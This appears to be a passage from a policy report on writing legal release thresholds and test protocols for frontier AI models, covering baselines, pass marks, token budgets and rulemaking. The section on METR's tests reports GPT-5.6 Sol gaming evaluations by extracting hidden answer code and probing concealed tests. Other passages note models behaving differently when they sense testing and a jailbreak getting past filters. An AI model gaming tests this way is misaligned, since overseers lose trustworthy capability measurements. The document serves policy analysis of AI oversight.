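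A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and S. 5616 compared it with a world without any covered frontier model. But as a fixed baseline ages, a regulator may block a model for giving help that people can already download for free. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The industry's newer scale for jailbreaks goes further. Its baseline shifts as models improve, so a score of zero in 2026 may mean something else in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

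Anthropic's argument also depends on the factual claim that other models could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with that claim, and people who defend networks are well placed to know. But neither they nor the government published a side-by-side test that would let an outsider check. Models that can find the same flaws could also differ in how useful they are to a criminal. One that finds a flaw on the first try for a dollar is more useful than one that takes fifty tries and requires an expert to sort the results.

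Even if other models match Fable 5, the conclusion follows only if they would stay available. A model with published weights will, but a hosted American model might not, since Commerce could send its developer the same letter. Anthropic answered that applying such a test to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. That harm is a strong objection to the test, but by raising it Anthropic concedes that the government partly controls the alternatives.

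Finally, the argument treats the Amazon demonstration as a fair sample of what the jailbreak could unlock. If the same technique could also have unlocked Fable 5's more advanced abilities, a comparison on the few tasks in the Amazon paper would understate the danger. Anthropic thought the technique reached only the safety margin of its filters. Officials may have had evidence of something worse, or may only have feared it.

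On the public record, Anthropic's argument makes it doubtful that withdrawing Fable 5 alone reduced the risk of cyberattacks by much. The argument does not show that the ability is harmless, or that a law covering all hosted models would be pointless. The Atlantic Council proposes that public criteria define which capabilities trigger review and the severity that separates "a patchable bug from a national-security emergency". Those criteria would also have to specify the baseline, because otherwise each side could choose the one that favors its position.

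### A published hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, a proposal from November 2026, would replace the single threshold with a series of levels. It names no author or organisation, so readers cannot tell whose interests it reflects. It criticises the lack of an agreed way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous. Nuclear facilities, by comparison, fall into hazard categories with required safeguards for each. Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale for AI together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own safeguards. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then verify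 that the safeguards match the levels.

A series of capability thresholds, each requiring more safeguards, suits AI better than a single threshold above which release is banned. A developer whose model scored slightly above one threshold in the series would only have to add the next set of safeguards, so a measurement error would have smaller consequences. Because the thresholds are public, the developer could also start building those safeguards during training.

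The Energy Department's system for nuclear facilities, one of the two models that the proposal names, shows how the levels could be built. The department sorts facilities by how serious a release would be if nothing mitigated it, using the amount of radioactive material on site as a guide. Under a 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in the lowest of three categories, and 900 grams put it in the next. Safeguards are considered afterwards and do not lower the category. The same approach to AI would put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same level while allowing different safeguards for the public and for a few approved users. However, no quantity in an AI model corresponds to the weight of plutonium at a facility.

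Biosafety levels are a closer match. These four grades of laboratory precaution, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps set, rest on expert judgement about how easily a germ spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. They also depend on the work the laboratory does with the germ. Anthropic loosely modelled its first safety levels on them in 2023, which shows that such levels can be written for AI, and that the lower ones are much easier to define than the upper ones.

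Six months would be very fast for work that took nuclear regulators decades. The proposal also doesn't consistently distinguish hazard, which is what a model could do without protections, from risk, which is what remains once they are in place. It grades models by "hazard levels" but ties the strength of protections to how risky the model is. If officials graded models by the remaining risk, better safeguards would lower a model's level, and the lower level would require fewer safeguards. To avoid this circularity, officials have to grade the model as if it had no protections.

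### A sample clause for cyber capability

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It is deliberately general.

> (a) A covered model has restricted cyber capability if, with its safeguards removed and with the tools and expert help a well-funded attacker could obtain, it can complete a listed type of intrusion into a defended network without a person directing each step, and do so substantially more reliably or cheaply than the same attacker could with the baseline tools.
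>
> (b) The baseline tools are those that anyone could obtain on the reference date and that no government order could withdraw.
>
> (c) The agency shall publish the listed types of intrusion, the meaning of "substantially" and the reference date, and may change them only by rule.
>
> (d) A developer may release a model with restricted cyber capability only if its safeguards meet the agency's published standard for that form of release.
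>
> (e) If, after the required tests, the probability that a model has restricted cyber capability is still above a published level, the developer shall secure and contain the model as though it had that capability.

Paragraph (b) is a compromise on marginal risk. Published weights count towards the baseline because they will stay in circulation whatever the agency does. Hosted models do not count, so developers could not use one another's hosted models to justify a release. The agency can change the reference date, but only publicly. If it never did, it would eventually restrict new models for matching old ones that are freely available, so developers would need a way to petition for a change.

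Under this clause, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would either both have restricted capability or both lack it. If they had it, the June dispute would have been about whether Fable 5's filters still met the published standard for public release after the Amazon paper, a narrower question than whether the model threatened national security. Astra would have come under paragraph (e) in August if OpenAI's doubts exceeded the published level, and under paragraph (d) by the start of September. If the law's definition of a covered model included research systems, OpenAI's July prototype would also have come under paragraph (e), even though the company never meant to release it.

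Lawyers would probably argue most over the word "substantially". The agency could define it as twice the success rate or half the cost, though either figure would be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit. Developers could still plan around it as long as two teams testing the same model would get roughly the same ratio.

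## How a threshold becomes a test

Two teams can apply the same threshold to the same model and reach opposite results if one gives the model a few minutes and no tools, while the other gives it a week and hacking software. A release rule that depends on a capability therefore needs a test protocol, a written procedure that settles such choices before testing starts.

An agency could not simply adopt an existing protocol. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice asking for comments on draft voluntary guidance, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July NAAIMES, a network of government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers tests that software can score. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, long tasks that a model carries out as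 an agent, and trials of how much a model helps people. Release decisions would depend heavily on the omitted tests, so the agency would have to build much of its protocol from other guides and its own work.

### What the protocol has to fix

For a threshold to give the same answer twice, the protocol has to settle at least these points:

- The task set. The tasks must resemble the danger and be hard enough to separate models near the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that its collection of short hacking tasks contained only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the collection could no longer show how good the model was.
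- Tools and budget. The budget is usually a limit on how many tokens a model may read and write as it works.
- Elicitation effort. NAAIMES suggests that testers adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the tasks and report results only from the rest, because prompts tuned to particular tasks exaggerate a model's ability. It also advises comparing early results with the developer's own scores, since a badly configured copy of a model can do worse than the real one. A legal test would have to add how much tuning is enough.
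- Safeguards on or off. Testing without them requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave the testing organisation METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions.
- The version of the model. A developer may keep training a model after testers have finished with it.
- The number of runs, because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.
- The pass mark. For a dangerous ability, this is the score at which the model counts as having it.
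- Doubtful results, such as a run that crashes, a refusal, or a task that the model solves by cheating.

A model may behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is being tested, so the protocol should make tasks look like ordinary use.

### How the budget moves the result

The token budget for a test can by itself determine whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest hacking tasks that the newest models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law set its threshold at one working day, the same models would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

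Longer tasks use more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest attempts first, and those are usually the ones that matter most to a regulator. No model tested on AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have given every model a score of zero. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a budget that is adequate today will increasingly understate the capabilities of later models. But extra tokens barely helped on a set of health questions, where a model cannot check its answers the way it can check code by running it.

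*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a model's score over a range of budgets instead of at one. This is good practice for researchers, but a release rule needs one answer. The agency could keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, though this might never happen at an affordable price. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, when AISI stopped. Or the agency could set the budget at what a realistic attacker could afford. That fits the purpose of a release rule better, but tokens get cheaper, so an attacker with $10,000 will be able to buy more attempts next year. A model below the threshold at launch could then cross it without changing. The protocol would therefore need to set a date for retesting.

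### Ten attempts and a 50% pass mark

The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

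AISI was describing these models, not deciding whether to license them, and it proposed no pass mark. Suppose a rule said that a model has a restricted ability if it completes such an attack in at least half of its attempts. The April version would seem to fall below that mark and the May version above it, but neither result is good enough to confirm this.

The usual way to express this doubt is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes in ten attempts, the exact method sets the lower end at the rate where a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end at the rate where it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The interval for six successes in ten runs from about 26% to 88%, so both include 50%. A model that truly succeeds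 half the time would get three or fewer successes in about one test out of six, and six or more in well over a third of tests.

Even the improvement from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. The later version is probably better, since it also finished a second simulated attack that the earlier one had failed to finish, but the ten runs on The Last Ones are not enough to show this.

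More runs narrow the interval. If the April success rate held, 9 successes in 30 runs would put that version's whole interval below 50%. The May version's success rate is closer to 50%, so it would take about 110 runs, with 66 successes, to put its whole interval above 50%. A regulator cannot count on getting those exact results, so it has to ask how likely a test of a given size is to give a clear result. The table shows how many successes put the whole interval above 50%, and how often a model with a true success rate of 60% or 70% would get that many.

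| Runs | Successes needed | Chance of a clear verdict if the true rate is 60% | If the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 98% |
| 200 | 115 | 79% | Over 99% |

The same figures apply in reverse to models at 40% and 30%. About 50 runs are usually enough to show which side of the threshold a model is on if it is 20 percentage points away, 200 if it is 10 points away and 800 if it is 5 points away. At 100 million tokens a run, 200 runs would use 20 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000, which a company that spends billions on development can afford.

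Some models will be too close to the threshold to classify, however many runs the agency orders. The protocol needs a third verdict for them, "unresolved", with consequences that developers know in advance. For example, the protocol could require more runs up to a fixed limit, then stricter containment until new evidence arrives.

A legal test must count every run. Suppose a developer may release a model that completes fewer than five of ten attempts, and may repeat the test if it doesn't like the result. A model with a true success rate of 60% would pass a single test about 17% of the time, and would pass at least one of five tests about 60% of the time. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which testers record their method before they collect any data. In a legal test, that record would include the number of runs.

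### Choosing what the pass mark counts

An average success rate of 50% may be the wrong threshold for an attack that a criminal can attempt repeatedly. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten on average has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The April results would put Mythos Preview over a threshold of "at least one success in ten runs" but under one of "a majority of runs". The first measure better reflects the danger of break-ins that are easy to repeat, while the average is fairer for an attack that a defender would notice and block after one failure.

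A low threshold success rate makes it harder to clear a model. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. It would take about 370 consecutive failures to show that the rate is below 1%. So if a statute applies to any model whose ability "cannot be ruled out", it should state the success rate below which the agency will treat the ability as absent.

More runs of the same attack, even if they all succeed, also don't show whether a model could attack other targets. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly protected company, with no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Testing a threshold that refers to a defended network, as the sample clause for cyber capability does, requires test networks with working defences, and AISI has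 said it will build some.

### When a model cheats

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were over 100, each taking people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the concealed tests would check.

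METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a law had set a threshold at one working week, or 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it would have depended on the scoring rule.

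There is an argument for each rule. The reason for counting cheating as failure is that a model that copies the answer has not shown it can do the engineering. But a thief does not care whether his software cheats, and finding a hole in a test system is itself a kind of hacking skill, so a test of hacking ability could reasonably give some credit for it. Discarding the runs, which seems neutral, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it learns most from.

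METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure could also create a bad incentive if a regulator adopted it. A model that cheats more would get a lower capability score, so a developer might gain from leaving the cheating uncorrected. A better legal rule would treat a cheating run as invalid and have the testers close the loophole and run the task again. If too many runs were still invalid, the result would be unresolved, and the stricter duties would apply until the developer supplied a model testers could measure. The protocol would also have to define cheating. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models do either.

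METR did not treat any of its three figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That is sensible expert judgement, and an agency will sometimes need it too. But a developer could not have predicted the verdict from a published pass mark.

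### Measuring help to people

Thresholds for biological weapons usually refer to the help a model gives a person, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. The direct way to measure it is a randomised trial in which two groups attempt the same work, one with the model and one without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind for laboratory biology, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of the day, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 had the internet without AI.

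Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The difference could easily have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

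This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people succeeded that the AI group's true success rate could have been anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

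Other measures suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by about 1.4 times, though the uncertainty range included no effect. A regulator that counted only finished viruses would find no measurable help, while one that counted progress could find a little. Hong and colleagues registered completion as their main measure before the trial began, and a regulator should likewise register the measure for a legal test in advance.

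A trial like this is too slow and expensive to run before every release. Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and GPT-5 came out while they were still working. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. The paper warns that its results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. People also get better at using AI, so repeating the trial with the same models might give different results.

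Such trials would be more useful for checking cheaper tests. The models in this trial had done very well on written biology questions, often better than experts, yet they helped novices much less than one would expect from those scores. An agency could run a larger trial every year or two, give the same models its written tests, and see which scores correlate with real help in the laboratory. It could then set its pass mark on the written test. Nuclear regulators similarly used core damage frequency as a proxy for deaths that nobody could count.

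### China's published pass marks

China already makes some AI services pass a numerical test. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that binding regulations from 2023, the Interim Measures, govern these services directly and that more detailed documents support them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which must register with the authorities before opening to the public.

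The standard gives sample sizes and required rates for both the training data and the finished model.

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
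| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The provider, or a testing firm it hires, carries out the assessment and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator's local offices can also test the service themselves. The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, the regulator uses the standard's figures as pass or fail criteria when it considers a filing.

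Luck matters much less in a sample of 1,000 than it did in AISI's ten attempts. A service that truly gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would pass one of the 1,000-question checks about 99 times in 100, and a service at 88% about three times in 100. The questions are the weak point, because each provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 and updates it every month. The standard fixes how many questions each type of risk needs but not how hard they must be, so two services that both score 90% may have answered questions of very different difficulty. In an introduction to its English translation of the standard, the research centre CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

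The test mostly checks the content a model generates. Its 31 listed risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, several kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. None specifically covers breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, though a broad heading such as "endangering national security" might cover some requests for help with them. A model that could complete The Last Ones could pass, because nobody measures its full capabilities.

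The 90% rate would also be far too low for dangerous instructions. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 10% chance of getting a usable answer, a person who tried ten wordings would have a 65% chance of getting at least one. The rate is easier to defend for offensive or defamatory text, where one bad answer does limited harm.

American drafters could still borrow the limit on refusing harmless questions. Without that limit, a developer could pass a safeguard test by blocking nearly everything. A test with both limits would have counted the extra refusals from Fable 5's new filter as well as the attacks it blocked.

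## What the statute fixes and what the agency sets

Whether a model goes on sale can depend on a token budget or a pass mark, so a developer needs to know which document contains that number and who can change it. Congress could write the number into the statute, tell an agency to set it by regulation, or leave it to the people who run the tests.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a precise rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a broad standard, because someone has to judge afterwards what was reasonable. The July FRONTIER Act has a precise rule in its 10²⁶ threshold for coverage and a broad standard in its phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The duty of care in the Senate draft that Stan described in September is also a broad standard.

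Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules and broad standards differ mainly in when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide most of this beforehand when they write a precise rule, while a broad standard leaves it to be decided case by case. A precise rule is therefore worth the effort when many similar cases arise.

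Suppose an agency could spend $20 million writing a precise rule and $500,000 applying it to each model, or $2 million writing a broad standard and $2 million applying it to each model. The precise rule becomes cheaper after 12 reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier laboratories in June. If each released four models a year, the agency would reach 12 reviews in about seven months. If the agency had to rewrite the rule every six months, and each rewrite cost as much as the original, the rule would cost more than the standard.

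This calculation leaves out the developer's costs. A company pays for a training run long before it seeks to release the model, and under a broad standard it would not know until afterwards whether the model was acceptable. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing a precise test that a developer can pass to meet the broad standard, while letting a developer with an unusual model show in another way that it meets the standard. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulatory guides describe methods that the agency accepts, and a plant operator may propose a different one.

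### Four layers of law

The parts of a release regime can sit in four layers, which differ in how easily someone can change or challenge them.

| Layer | What it might contain | Who can change it | Usual time | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The harms that count; the power to block a release | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Years, though sometimes weeks after a disaster | People it injures, on constitutional grounds |
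| Binding rule | Capability thresholds and pass marks | The agency, after public comment | One year to several | Companies and others it injures, in federal court |
| Guidance | Worked examples on each side of a threshold | The agency | Weeks or months | Rarely anyone, unless the agency treats it as binding |
| Test protocol | Task sets and software settings | The testing office | Days to months | Usually only someone affected by a decision based on it |

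The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the under secretary to make every regulation under section 553 of title 5, the general procedure for federal rules. A final rule under that section normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Congress can void a new rule by a joint resolution, subject to the president's veto. If the rule is voided, the agency may not issue a similar one without a new statute. In *Corner Post* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the person suing, so a developer founded long after a threshold is set can still challenge it.

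Guidance is much easier to change than a rule, but an agency that treats it as binding may lose in court for skipping the comment stage. A small office with many rules to write would be tempted to use guidance this way.

A change in the test protocol can have the same effect as a change in the threshold. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone would have put the newest models over a threshold of one working day, so a testing office could change the outcome by changing that setting. To prevent this, the agency could write a formula for the budget into the regulation, such as the number of tokens an attacker could buy for $10,000, and have the testing office publish the resulting figure each quarter. The regulation can't simply refer to "the latest protocol", because a regulation can incorporate another document only in a specific edition.

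The July FRONTIER text leaves much of this detail to the IVOs, the licensed private assessors. Each applicant for an IVO licence submits a plan that proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting a licence, and must revoke the licence if new technology makes the methods obsolete. This lets methods change without a new regulation. But two licensed IVOs could measure the same model differently, and a developer could hire the one whose method suits it. The bill also requires regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the difference.

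### The argument for leaving numbers to the agency

Rep. Sara Jacobs's office quotes her as saying the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The usual argument for this approach, in which an agency sets the numbers, is that capabilities change quickly, Congress amends laws slowly and the agency will have more expertise.

Capabilities change quickly enough to make tests obsolete within months, as the UK institute found when one model solved all of its hardest short hacking tasks. The list of dangers also grows. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the November revision of the FRONTIER Act adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which suggests that the Act's co-author found the July text incomplete after four months.

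But how many deaths are too many is a value judgement that does not change with new technology, and elected legislators are better placed to make it than a testing office. The drafts mostly set the harm threshold in the statute. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's bill does so, as does the July FRONTIER text. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), sets the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, but leaves each developer to define its own capability thresholds.

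The July FRONTIER text also puts part of the baseline in the statute, though not very clearly. It defines catastrophic risk to include weapons assistance that "is not publicly available". A separate clause excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer in Anthropic's position in June could cite the first phrase to argue that rival public models already give the same help, while the government could cite the second to argue that those models do not count. If the bill passed with both phrases, only Congress could change the text, and until it did, a court would have to reconcile them.

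The second premise is that Congress amends laws slowly. Congress passed the main US law on industrial chemicals in 1976 and did not overhaul its core provisions until 2016. Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Congress can move fast in a crisis. It passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a legislature reacting to a crisis is unlikely to weigh technical details such as token budgets carefully.

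Agencies are also slow to write rules. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks gave the responsible agency two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The agency published its proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

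According to Hashim and colleagues, most duties in the SAFE draft would start after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will be about a fifth of its starting level by then. The FRONTIER Act allows only 180 days for its main rules, which looks optimistic for an office that does not yet exist. So letting the agency set the numbers saves time only after it has written its first rules, and only if it revises them faster than it wrote them.

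Congress can reduce the harm from delay by writing a fallback into the statute. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates, after which the law would automatically ban untreated waste from landfills. The agency largely met the dates, partly because industry also wanted the standards in time. An AI statute could require each developer to follow the thresholds in its own published safety plan, without loosening them, until the agency's thresholds take effect. The developers' thresholds would vary in quality, but they already exist.

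The claim about expertise is a forecast, and it depends on what the agency is compared with. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, makes a strong case against leaving the details to states or the market. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Because AI companies choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. Federal agencies have decades of experience writing complex rules, and Bullock argues that the government should start building the same capacity for AI now because it cannot do so in a crisis.

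Bullock's argument supports giving the agency power over auditing, but the July FRONTIER text does so only in part. It provides for detailed regulations on the IVOs that assess very large developers. Its wording on the yearly compliance audit of all large developers is close to that of Illinois, and its rulemaking section lists no qualifications for those auditors. Bullock also admits that the quality of the rules would depend on a Commerce Department whose secretary has generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns.

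A U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would start with a testing programme and then have officials recommend standards, certification and licensing based on the results. This would avoid setting numerical thresholds before there was evidence for them. But if Congress then had to enact the recommendations, that final step would be the slowest.

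In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. It preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. Existing agencies would at least have staff. An industry-led standard can be technically good, but it lets companies set the thresholds they must meet, and the government would still need a rule to make it binding.

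### What the courts require Congress to write

Three lines of Supreme Court cases limit how much authority Congress can give an agency or how freely the agency can use it.

Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its power to legislate. In practice, courts uphold a statute if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking one only in 1935, and it has upheld instructions as broad as setting air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a challenge to a telephone subsidy by six votes to three. An instruction to block models that pose an unacceptable danger would probably pass too, especially if the statute listed the harms and factors to consider. A careful drafter would include that list even if the current test doesn't require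 it, because the three dissenters wanted a stricter one.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that a general phrase about the best way to reduce emissions did not let the agency push the country away from coal power. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include a power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

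Either approach would hurt an AI agency that tried to base a release ban on general statutory language. The July FRONTIER text lets the under secretary make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to administer the IVO system. The June draft had the same phrase but set no clear penalty for a developer whose auditor found its safeguards inadequate. Bullock thinks the agency might try to fill that gap by regulation, but that a clear statutory power would be far safer in court. The same applies to the SAFE draft's limits on how fast a company's models may improve. If Congress wants an agency to have such a large power, it should say so explicitly in the statute.

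Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves the best reading of an ambiguous statute. For the previous forty years, under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. If a statute banned models with "dangerous cyber capability" and said no more, a court could now replace even a careful agency definition with its own.

But the Court recognised that Congress can still leave that choice to the agency, either by expressly letting it define a term or by using words such as "appropriate" that give it room for judgement. A judge then asks whether the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly. So a drafter could write that a model has restricted cyber capability "if it meets criteria that the agency sets by rule", and then list what the criteria must take into account. Courts also still tend to defer to agencies on technical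 facts, such as whether a benchmark predicts real attacks. Under these cases, Congress must name the power and its purpose but can let the agency set the pass mark.

### Type certificates and special conditions

Aviation law has had to deal with designs that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. A new type of aircraft needs a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) finding that the design meets the safety rules. The design must generally meet the rules in force on the date of application. For a large airliner, the application stays valid for five years. If the work takes longer, the manufacturer can ask for an extension but must then meet the rules in force on a later date. The FAA and the manufacturer record the applicable rules in a document called the certification basis, so the engineers know early what they must prove.

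When the existing rules are inadequate for a design because it has a "novel or unusual" feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are additional requirements for that design. They must provide a level of safety equivalent to the ordinary rules. The FAA normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final version with its reasons, much as it would for a general rule. It can issue the conditions without first taking comments when it has already taken them on nearly identical conditions for another aircraft.

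Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787-8 on 28 March 2003. It planned to use large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and burn in ways that older types do not. The existing battery rules dated from the 1960s, with additions in the late 1970s after fires in nickel-cadmium batteries. On 30 April 2007 the FAA proposed special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries. They had to stay at safe temperatures during any foreseeable charging, and their design had to prevent uncontrolled overheating. The pilots' union asked that crews be able to put out a battery fire, but the FAA decided that other controls, such as a fireproof container, could be enough. It published the final conditions on 11 October 2007, and they took effect on 13 November. The 787 received its certificate in August 2011.

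In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within ten days, one parked in Boston and one flying over Japan, and the FAA grounded all US-registered 787s. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but both failures happened before the whole fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not properly allowed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had missed this during certification.

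The FAA had identified the right danger more than five years before the fires, and its condition against uncontrolled overheating was clear enough. But it accepted weak evidence that the design met that condition. In March 2008 an industry standards body published stricter tests for such batteries, but the FAA did not require Boeing to use them. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it set a sensible threshold for a new capability but accepted a developer's estimate that a safeguard would almost never fail.

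### A special condition for an AI model

Suppose testers find, before launch, that a new model can persuade employees to give up their passwords far more reliably than any human fraudster. The published thresholds cover only technical intrusion, so the model doesn't exceed any of them. Without a procedure for this case, officials would have to approve the model, interpret the thresholds more broadly to cover it, or call the company and ask it to wait. OpenAI's limited rollout of GPT-5.6 is an example of the last option.

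An AI statute that borrowed the FAA's mechanism would first need a finding to replace "novel or unusual". The agency might have to show, from tests it could describe, that the model has an ability no published threshold covers and that this ability could plausibly cause harm on the scale named in the statute. Novelty alone should not be enough, since nearly every frontier model does something new.

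It would also need a substitute for equivalent safety, which is harder. The FAA can compare a new battery with decades of experience with aircraft safety, but an AI agency has no measured level of safety to match. The nearest equivalent is to compare safeguards. If the law requires a certain resistance to jailbreaks for a model that can help break into a power company, it could require the same resistance for a model that can deceive the company's staff.

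The FAA took almost six and a half months from proposing the battery conditions to putting them into effect. That was tolerable for an aircraft still years from certification, but it is longer than most AI release schedules allow. A special condition for an AI model might give the developer and outside experts two weeks to comment, with a secret annex for details that would help attackers. The condition should expire after a year unless the agency turns it into a general rule. The FAA kept issuing special conditions for lithium batteries on other aircraft for years, and a developer should not have to work out the law from decisions about its rivals' models.

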